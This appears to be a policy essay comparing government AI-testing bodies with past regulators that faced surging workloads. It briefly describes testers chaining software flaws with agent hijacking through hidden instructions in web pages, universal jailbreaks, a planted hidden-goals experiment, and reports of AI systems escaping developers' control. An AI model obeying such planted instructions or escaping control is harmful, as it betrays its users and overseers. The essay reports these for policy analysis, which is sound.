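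Good tests use a lot of computing. The UK institute warned in July that low-budget tests can make a model look safer than it is, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts to break into a practice network. If testers run only ten attempts, there is a 60% chance that all of them will fail and the model will look harmless. Over 100 attempts, which a determined attacker could make, the chance that all of them will fail is below 1%.

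The staff have to understand both AI and the dangers they are testing for, such as hacking or biological threats. Some tests use classified or dangerous information, so testers need security clearances and secure rooms. Somebody with the power to act has to receive the results in time to change the model, delay its release or warn the public.

### The tests of ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can use a web browser and other software on a person's behalf. The British and American bodies both tested it, and OpenAI (2025) described the results in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*.

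The American testers got early access in July to learn how the system worked. They had at most about two weeks with it before its release on July 17, and they kept testing afterwards. They found two previously unknown security flaws, which looked useless at first because other protections blocked an attacker from using them. The testers then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

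The British testers had more time. They began in May 2025 and examined the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which came out in August. OpenAI gave them unfinished versions of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and its internal rules on what to block. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, single techniques that get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden question. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports, and the company responded by changing its software, retraining the programs that detect dangerous requests, and adjusting how it enforced its rules.

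This is the company's own account, but it is good evidence that government testers can find problems a leading developer has missed. Repeated testing also suits AI better than a single examination, because each repair can be tested. But the American testers found a serious problem in a product people were already using. OpenAI could fix it in a day because part of the problem was in ordinary software. A company cannot count on correcting a model's tendency to deceive people that quickly.

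Safeguards have improved since the institute began testing. Its testers once found universal jailbreaks in minutes but later needed hours, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance*, which describes the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The testers still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

### Staff, money and powers

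The British staff figure below comes from the annual report of DSIT (2026), the science department that then ran the AI Security Institute. The institute's website gives its yearly budget, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives the recent addition. The pay range comes from the institute's job advertisement, *Cybersecurity Researcher*. The American budget comes from Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

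| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff (March 2026) | Very small, with no permanent leader (November 2026) | Over 125, including lawyers and policy staff (2025) |
| Budget | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Up to $10 million (fiscal 2026) | Part of the Commission's budget, including about €9 million for outside help with testing (2025 tender) |
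| Pay | £65,000 to £145,000 for cybersecurity researchers | Federal pay scales | EU pay scales |
| Legal power over developers | None | None | Can demand information and access, impose fines and restrict a model (since August 2026) |
| Access before release | Voluntary agreements with the major developers (July 2026) | Voluntary | Developers must assess the riskiest models but need no approval |
| Published results | Continuing (November 2026) | Stopped by August 2026 | Mainly guidance and a code of practice (July 2025) |

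The British institute is by far the best equipped for testing. It also has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. If the government spread the extra £120 million over three years, the institute's annual budget would rise by about 60%.

The institute also gets around civil service pay limits by adding an allowance to salaries. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher* advertises a junior post there with a base salary of £35,720 and a "technical talent allowance" of £29,280 to £39,280, which roughly doubles it. The total is still far below what leading AI companies pay, so the institute has to attract people who want to do public work for a few years. Several of its leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their knowledge of how the companies work is valuable, but staff who may want to return to a company have some reason not to offend it.

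### Britain's institute without legal powers

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the science secretary, told Parliament that the new name better reflected its focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute still studies whether people could lose control of AI.

When an MP asked that July whether the government would give the institute statutory powers, Clark (2025) answered in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use. For example, a medical regulator would deal with an AI tool that diagnoses disease. This makes sense for many products, but no British regulator has the job of deciding whether a general-purpose model is too dangerous to release.

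Westminster Brief records that in May 2026 the MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that the institute's testing had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether Britain should reconsider its voluntary approach. The minister replied that some of the images were already illegal and that the government would enforce the law. Enforcement can punish those responsible, but only after the images exist. The case is weaker evidence about the quality of the institute's tests than about the voluntary approach, because the institute could not have blocked the release whatever its tests found.

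The voluntary approach has worked better for finding faults than for preventing releases. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026) says that the institute's testing has found many vulnerabilities in models. Developers have good reason to cooperate, because they get free expert testing and can repair faults before attackers use them, but they have much less reason when a test might delay an important product for months.

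The government of Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, abolished the science department and moved the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. In Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, the peer Lionel Tarassenko warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, which he said was equal to three generations of frontier models. The institute has kept publishing so far, and its new position gives its findings a short route to decision-makers.

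It used that route in November, when it wrote to Burnham about AI companies using AI to build their next models. The institute said it believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the institute's view that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will work for much more capable systems.

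Burnham had the letter published on November 30 and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. He also plans to seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the agreement would cover human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks, and keeping AI from people who would misuse it. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing, but he did not order them to do anything. The institute's warning reached the top of government quickly, but the government still had no power to act on it directly.

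### The American centre since 2023

The Biden administration placed the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that includes "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.

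In April 2026 the US government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST has been acting director since, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, although the United States has most of the leading developers.

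The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why. OpenAI, one of the companies it tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Without the reports, outsiders cannot tell whether the centre is still testing thoroughly, and other researchers cannot build on its methods. The centre may have good reason to keep a particular finding secret, such as a hacking technique that still works. That does not justify withholding every report, since it could publish its scores and leave out the dangerous details.

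In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November, the Associated Press cited two anonymous former government officials as saying that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

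Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Supporters think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Britain has also moved its testers closer to its head of government, so the reporting line alone does not prove that the American centre has lost its independence. It is more worrying that the centre also has no permanent leader and no published reports, because the public would have little chance of noticing interference. The Commerce Department, where the centre used to sit, was hardly neutral either, since it promotes American business, much as the AEC promoted the reactors it regulated.

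### Executive Order 14409 and its secret test

In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed national security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. A model that scores above a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer is then asked to let the government use it for up to 30 days before giving it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Those partners get access before the public so they can strengthen their defences. Participation is voluntary.

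The director of the NSA helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside can catch a mistake, and that the order has no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. It proposes that NIST publish those criteria and that publicly funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, with the government keeping the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and staff with security clearances, and they do not depend on AI companies for money.

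Secrecy is useful here because developers could train their models to do well or badly on a published test, and attackers could learn from it which techniques worry the NSA. The IAEA can publish the exact amount of plutonium that concerns it, 8 kg, because knowing the figure doesn't help anyone change what their plutonium weighs, whereas a model's score is easier to manipulate. An outside check by people with clearances would make mistakes less likely while keeping the questions secret, so the federation's first proposal seems worth the extra time. Its second proposal would hardly weaken security.

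In September, after several AI systems had escaped their developers' control, Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By November his administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

Congress may give the centre a firmer legal basis. On June 25 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that insufficient. He proposed $100 million and no limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire, then withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. Even with the full $20 million, the centre would have less than a quarter of the British institute's regular budget. The bill would make the centre harder to abolish but would not by itself make the companies submit their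 models.

### The EU's powers and its missing standards

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Like the thresholds Bengio and colleagues described, this one does not count computing power used after training.

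Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model itself or hire experts to test it, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much stronger than those of the British and American bodies. But a developer does not need the office's permission to release a model, and only some of the office's staff work on the safety of advanced models.

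The delayed parts of the act concern "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. The act requires these systems to be suitably accurate and use suitable data, but it does not say exactly how a company should measure either. European standards bodies were supposed to fill in the details. A company that followed an official standard could then presume it was complying with the act.

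In 2023 the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to finish the standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline. Their committees rely heavily on experts sent by companies, and those experts have to reach broad agreement on each text. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until the standards were ready or a final date arrived, whichever came first. The European Parliament and the member governments preferred fixed dates and agreed on them in May 2026.

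| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Power to enforce those rules | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as lifts | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The delay spared companies from guessing what the law required. It also left job applicants and borrowers without the promised protection for another 16 months and rewarded companies whose experts had been slow in helping to write the standards. Fixed dates were better than the Commission's proposal, which would have let the committees postpone the law further by taking longer.

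For general-purpose models, the EU used a quicker method. Independent experts started work on a code of practice in autumn 2024, took comments from about a thousand participants, and published it in July 2025. The code was easier to write than the standards because it is voluntary and covers fewer subjects. The experts could also settle disagreements themselves instead of waiting for every company to be satisfied.

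### A new agency or stronger old ones

Some American politicians want a separate agency for advanced AI. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body that would license the developers of the most powerful models. Such an agency could offer special pay and would have no duty to promote the industry. But it would take years to create and would have to compete with everyone else for the same few experts.

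In 2025 the two senators introduced a bill to put mandatory testing in the Department of Energy instead, which already has supercomputers, secure laboratories and staff who work on nuclear weapons. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a commentary, argues that any government response to AI must include rebuilding the government's own expertise. Existing agencies also know their fields. The FDA, for example, can judge a medical AI product better than a general AI agency could, but that expertise does not give anyone authority over the model on which thousands of such products are built.

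The quickest sensible course is probably to give one existing testing body a legal right to access models, enough money and a duty to publish, while the agencies that already regulate particular products continue to do so. Congress could make the body a separate agency later. As at the FDA, user fees from companies could let the body's income grow with its workload, but would also make it dependent on negotiations with the industry.

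### Dario Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Amodei (2026) then proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

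The plan would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block training that looked too risky. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Most training would go ahead unless the government objected, whereas nobody may run a nuclear reactor until the NRC licenses it.

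The waiting period is meant to address the danger described in the British institute's letter. If each model helps to build a better one, a fault that testers miss in one model could pass to later models before anyone notices. Testing only before public release would come too late, because the company would already have been using the model internally.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge deserves attention because a large company can pay for risk assessments more easily than a new competitor, and most of the people who best understand the proposed rules work for AI companies. But the waiting period would first restrict the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Congress could reduce the danger of capture by exempting less capable models and not letting companies choose their own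 evaluators.

Lost speed is a more serious objection. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. A wait of 60 to 90 days equals half to three-quarters of a four-month lead. Companies would lose less than that, because they could continue other research and sell their products during the wait. But they would have to wait again for each much stronger model, while developers in countries without the rule would not. This is a good reason to seek an international agreement, but it does less to justify doing nothing until one exists.

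The testers could probably handle the number of models. If five companies each built three much stronger models a year and each review took 75 days, the government would need just over three teams working full time. It is less certain that those teams would find the problems they were looking for. Governments could test this by repeating Anthropic's hidden-goals experiment with their own testers, giving some teams 30 days and others 60 or 90. If teams found many more of the planted goals with an extra month, the gain would justify a substantial delay. If they found few even in 90 days, the government would need better tests before longer reviews could help much.

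## How the cases compare

Britain and the United States announced bodies to test advanced AI within about a year of ChatGPT's release, faster than in most of the other cases. The fourth column of the table shows the time from the arrival of the new work, or a clear warning about it, to the first big changes in staff or rules.

| Case | What arrived | How fast the work grew | Time until staff or rules changed | What forced the change | Who paid | Main responses |
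|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor licensing, AEC | Orders for large reactors | From 4.3 to 18.3 applications a year | 1 year for more staff, about 9 for a separate regulator | Backlog, then distrust and the energy crisis | Taxpayers | Hiring, failed automation |
| Reactor licensing, NRC | Plans for advanced reactors | Surge expected | Law came before the surge; first major new rule took 2 more years | Congress and the president | Mostly companies, through fees | Deadlines, reuse of earlier reviews, some AI |
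| Nuclear inspection, IAEA | Iraq's secret programme, and more material to track | Steadily, on a frozen budget | 1 year for small changes, 6 for the Additional Protocol | Discoveries after the Gulf War | Member states | Wider access, cameras and seals, fewer routine checks |
| Recombinant DNA, NIH | A way to join DNA from different species | Eventually thousands of laboratories | Under 2 years | Biologists' own warning | NIH and the laboratories | A pause, precautions matched to risk, local committees |
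| Drug review, FDA | More evidence to read for each drug | Reviews took over 2 years by the 1980s | 30 years, from the 1962 law to the 1992 fees | Anger about delays | Drug companies | Fees, hiring, deadlines |
| Research funding, NSF | Sputnik, then AI | No caseload, but a widening gap with companies | About 1 year after Sputnik; no larger budget yet for AI | Fear of the Soviet Union | Taxpayers | A bigger budget then, money moved between fields now |
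| Scientific papers, arXiv and STOC | Papers written with AI | Doubled in 2 years at arXiv | 1 to 2 years | Overloaded moderators and reviewers | Mostly volunteers, with their time | Limits on submissions |
| Software flaws, curl and NIST | Flaws found with AI | At curl, from 3 or 4 reports a week to 10 a day at the peak | Months at curl, 2 years at NIST | Backlogs | Volunteers, some companies, the US government | Triage, a pause, public reporting |
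| Encryption, NIST | The threat of quantum computers, then attacks found by AI | Every system using an algorithm, all at once | New standards 8 years after the search began, 2 years before the AI attacks | Expectation of quantum computers | Governments for standards, owners for replacement | New standards, backups, deadlines |
| AI testing bodies | More capable models | About one model a month in Britain, each harder to test | 1 year for the first bodies, nearly 4 for the EU's powers | Warnings about future models | Taxpayers | Hiring, voluntary access, an EU law |

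### Doing less and hiring more

Institutions that could change their own rules usually did so within about two years. NIH could attach conditions to its grants, arXiv could limit submissions, and NIST could stop analysing every software flaw, all without a new law. Changes that required a law or a treaty tended to take longer, though Congress took only about a year to act after Sputnik. Freedom to act was not enough by itself. AEC managers could have written a standard review plan at any time, but five years into the boom they still had not finished one.

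Most of the quick changes reduced work through triage, limits or pauses. An institution can make those changes alone, but hiring depends on its funders. The FDA and the NRC can charge companies. arXiv relies on volunteers, so it limits papers. The IAEA can neither charge for extra plutonium nor refuse to count it, so it saves effort by checking less often in countries it has already investigated thoroughly. Money doesn't guarantee staff, as the FDA's unspent fees and unfilled posts show.

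The harm a backlog does depends on whether people can use the technology before the review is finished. Nobody may sell a new drug or run a reactor until a regulator approves it, so a slow review mostly hurts the company and the people who would have benefited. A flaw in curl, however, puts users at risk while the maintainers are still reading the report. The British and American AI testers are in a position closer to that of curl's maintainers than to the FDA's, because a company can release a model before they finish testing it.

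### Change without a disaster

Some of these cases fit the common belief that institutions change only after disasters. Thalidomide led to the 1962 drug law. The NRC began to study malfunctions properly only after Three Mile Island, although an engineer had described the danger in writing more than a year earlier. The IAEA got wider access only after its inspectors had missed an entire weapons programme.

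Institutions sometimes act without a disaster to prompt them. Biologists wrote rules for recombinant DNA before it was known to have harmed anyone. NIST began looking for new encryption when no quantum computer could threaten the existing kind, and the EU passed a law on general-purpose AI without waiting for a catastrophe. arXiv changed its rules because it had too many papers.

The weaker claim, that institutions acting before a disaster get less power, is more plausible. NIH's guidelines didn't bind private companies, and Congress couldn't agree on a law that would. Britain's AI institute cannot block a release. After thalidomide, by contrast, the FDA could keep any new drug off the market until its manufacturer proved that it worked. The EU's AI Act is the best counterexample, but the AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months, and the EU has already postponed other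 parts of the act.

The early measures were also a fairly small burden. Biologists put off a few kinds of experiment for seven months, and NIST ran a competition in which outside cryptographers did much of the work. Replacing the encryption is a much larger burden, and many organisations delayed it even after the standards were ready.

### The limits of ten cases

Most of these ten cases are American, most left good records, and nearly all involve an institution that was struggling or expected to struggle, so they are not a random sample. They leave out agencies that absorbed a surge so smoothly that nobody wrote about it, which probably makes institutions look worse than they are. The cases also overlap, since the NRC inherited the AEC's unfinished work and NIST appears in three of them.

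The times in the table depend on the starting date. The FDA's thirty years are counted from the law that increased the amount reviewers had to read. Counted from the AIDS protest of October 1988, the FDA took four years, which makes it look faster than the IAEA. Several of the cases are also unfinished, so a response that looks good in December 2026 may look like a mistake by 2028.

A better study would include every agency in one country whose caseload had doubled within five years, regardless of how the agency fared afterward. It could then compare the agencies that were free to hire, charge fees or change their rules with those that weren't.

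### Nuclear technology as a guide to AI

Three of the ten cases are nuclear, which is a problem if nuclear technology is a poor guide to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them into four problem areas.

| Problem area | Nuclear history that researchers use | Example of a lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
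| Early development | The discovery of fission, the Manhattan Project and the first plans for international control | Secrets leak, so developers should not leave safety work until just before a breakthrough |
| International security | Arms races and deterrence | Countries might hold back if rivals could sabotage their AI projects |
| International institutions | The IAEA and arms control treaties | Inspectors should track physical inputs, such as chips |
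| Domestic safety | Reactor licensing, liability and accident reporting | Developers should have to show that risks are below a set limit |

After the Second World War, the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international body would have controlled the raw materials and all dangerous nuclear work. According to one study in the review, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Burnham's proposed agreement on AI could meet the same objection, since most of the leading developers are American.

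The best-known proposal is an IAEA for AI, which could set standards, inspect developers and check that countries kept their promises. Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have called for an agency on that scale, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has cited the IAEA as an example. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) recounts both views and argues against them.

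Critics object first that inspectors would have nothing to count. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce and hard to make. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. But AI Frontiers argues that smugglers have still got large numbers of restricted chips into China, that Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and that better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

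Some researchers in Hatz's review are more hopeful. Baker thinks inspectors could verify an AI treaty about as well as past nuclear treaties if they focused on chips and governments developed the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues also favour controlling chips, but admit that chips give off no radiation and are harder to detect than nuclear material. They add that nothing in nuclear technology really compares to releasing a trained model, which anyone can then copy.

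Copying seems the more serious difficulty, because a model, unlike plutonium, can be stolen without anything going missing. Chip inspections might reveal who could train the next frontier model, but they could do nothing about open-weight models that are only months behind the leading closed ones. Inspectors could also miss undeclared sites, as they did in Iraq, although a huge data centre is probably harder to hide than a centrifuge workshop.

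Another objection is that companies build AI, whereas governments built the bomb. This counts against copying the IAEA, whose agreements are with states, but hardly against copying the NRC, because private manufacturers designed most American reactors and private utilities ran many of them.

AI Frontiers also points out that AI has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI Frontiers prefers to strengthen existing bodies, and suggests the FDA and the International Civil Aviation Organization as models. The FDA is an odd model for a technology that anyone can download, because the agency judges one product at a time for stated uses and can keep it off the market while evidence is missing.

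Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison is valuable even where the two technologies differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows what may fail, and makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. The second reason is the strongest. Statesmen once considered putting all dangerous nuclear work under one world body, but this is weak evidence that anyone should try it with AI, particularly since they didn't do it. Hatz's review could also be too favourable to the comparison, because it covers only works that drew lessons from nuclear history and made recommendations.

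Nuclear licensing is a better guide to AI regulation than nuclear material accounting. The AEC struggled with incomplete applications, unwritten standards and managers who never had time to fix either. These problems did not depend on the physics of reactors, so an AI regulator could have all of them too. The IAEA's methods depend much more on the physical properties of plutonium, which is heavy, rare and impossible to send electronically.

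### Decades or years

How much this matters depends on how much time institutions have. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will transform the economy and society over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word does not imply that AI will be unimportant. They argue that inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to adopt the product are separate steps, each with its own limit on how fast it can happen.

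Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that benefits and harms arrive when people deploy AI rather than when a company develops it. Institutions therefore get many chances to intervene. Since nobody can predict most of the harms, Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to invest in resilience, the ability to respond well to surprises.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect far less time. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in under ten years. Human research effort grows about 4% a year, while AI research effort grows about 25-fold. This is because the computing power available to run AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the same amount of computing power can run about ten times as many equally capable AI systems as a year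 earlier.

Suppose AI research effort has just reached the human level, and count each as 1 unit. A year later, humans contribute 1.04 units and AI contributes 25, so the total has grown thirteenfold. Progress would speed up by less than that, because many experiments take time no matter how many researchers work on them.

In the essay's thought experiment, the twentieth century runs ten times as fast, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that deciding within 24 hours would have been much riskier. If technology sped up tenfold and the institutions in the table did not, the IAEA would have spent the equivalent of sixty years of technological change writing its Additional Protocol, and NIST nearly eighty on its first post-quantum standards.

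Events in 2026 fit parts of both accounts. AI improved very quickly on reasoning tests, proved the Unique Games Conjecture and found weaknesses in working encryption. But mathematicians could not absorb OpenAI's proofs as fast as they arrived, maintainers have repaired only a small share of the flaws Anthropic reported, and drug applications to the FDA have grown only slowly since 2000. MacAskill and Moorhouse had predicted that mathematics and computer science would speed up most and drug development much less.

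The encryption discoveries fit less easily with the claim that harms arrive only with deployment. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses while testing models they had not released, and governments had to react at once. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that nobody is known to have used the weaknesses, and that running a model inside a company is a form of deployment. But most of their points of leverage come later, when a product reaches hospitals, banks or schools.

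Narayanan and Kapoor have also shifted their position a little. In September 2025, they wrote that their reasoning would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that it holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI improving itself. He still denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) maintain that the speed of people and organisations will limit change more than the speed of AI, but write that institutions "need serious reforms to keep serving their purpose".

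That limit is only partly reassuring, because regulators, referees and maintainers are among the slow organisations. When AI speeds up the earlier steps, their work piles up. Where the law makes everyone wait for a decision, as with reactors and drugs, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that institutions can adapt as they go. But attackers do not wait for flaws to be fixed, and AI companies do not have to wait for government tests before using a new model to build the next one. Institutions in those areas would be unwise to count on having decades to adapt.

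### AI as extra staff

If AI is producing the extra work, it could perhaps also check it. Nick Caputo of Johns Hopkins University has argued that bureaucracy may grow alongside powerful AI. He describes bureaucracy as how society perceives, reasons, decides and remembers on a large scale, and thinks AI could improve all four.

Broughel (*A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, 2026) replies that this leaves out what officials want. An agency that has already made up its mind could use AI to write a more impressive justification, and Broughel expects more activity without better decisions unless the incentives change too. In a note published with the essay, Caputo agrees that legal reforms are probably necessary. He adds that Congress, courts and the public could themselves use AI to examine agencies' decisions.

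The AEC is good evidence for Broughel's argument. It hired many more reviewers but issued hardly any more permits and licences. Managers were rewarded for moving applications along, so nobody fixed the methods. At curl, however, the maintainers wanted to repair every serious flaw, and their main problem was lack of time rather than poor incentives. AI that reliably judged which reports mattered would help them a great deal, even if it did little for a government department.

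Broughel's main example is the public comments that American agencies must invite before they issue a rule. A court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a significant comment. Expert comments used to be expensive to write, which suggested that the sender had relevant knowledge and a stake in the outcome. Once AI makes such comments nearly free, officials may discount them all, and people with real knowledge will stop writing them. Fabricated comments are an old problem, and they made up about 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule. But AI can make each one different and technically convincing.

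curl's experience suggests that this decline is not inevitable. Its maintainers were flooded with false reports too, but these nearly vanished as the models improved, and accurate ones took their place. A programmer can test a report by running the code, though. An official can't easily test a company's statement that a rule would double its costs, so rulemaking may have more trouble recovering.

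Financial regulators are already trying AI. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority supervises the conduct of about 35,500 firms and is due to take on roughly 60,000 more businesses for money-laundering checks, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026). It is exploring AI agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, which produce a billion rows of data a day. Staff could not read that much data, so the agents would do work that people would otherwise mostly leave undone. The regulator also plans to use AI to sort the information firms send in.

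Sorting firms by risk is triage, and it can miss dangerous cases that look routine. The regulator can estimate how many it misses by checking a random sample of the firms rated low-risk. Suppose the software marks 50,000 firms as low-risk, and investigators thoroughly check 300 of them at random and find nothing wrong. They can then be about 95% confident that no more than 1% of the 50,000, or 500 firms, are breaking the rules. If they checked 3,000 and still found nothing wrong, that limit would fall to about 50 firms. A regulator that dropped the random checks to save money would not know how many cases it was missing.

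Officials disagree about how much people need to check AI's work. A common rule is to keep a "human in the loop" to review what the AI does. Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called this "untenable" after staff and budget cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He would let AI agents work alone only with minimal access, on well-protected networks and under continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection wants to keep people involved, and compared careless use of AI to giving a gun to a child.

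Rojas's limits make sense for protecting computers, but they do less to prevent bad decisions, because an agent with almost no access can still recommend rejecting a farmer's valid claim. If there isn't time to read all the recommendations, someone should at least review a random sample and every decision that would be hard to reverse. Rojas is right that a rule requiring full review is worthless when no reviewers are left, and an agency that keeps such a rule anyway may be less safe than one that admits what it can't check.

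Savings from AI also have to be large to make up for big staff cuts. A State Department official estimated that the department's chatbot saves people about two hours a week. The NRC lost roughly a sixth of its staff. After a cut that size, each remaining employee has to do 48 hours' worth of work in 40, so the chatbot would save only a quarter of the eight hours needed. Agents that finish whole tasks could save far more than a chatbot, provided that checking their work doesn't take up the time saved.

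AI cannot supply legal authority. Better software will not get inspectors into Isfahan or let Britain's institute stop a release. Where an agency has authority, AI may make it too powerful. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn that AI could push societies towards a state that watches and controls too much, or towards one that loses its legitimacy to private groups with better AI. A regulator that can search a billion rows a day for market abuse could search them for other things, and lawmakers would have to decide which searches to allow.
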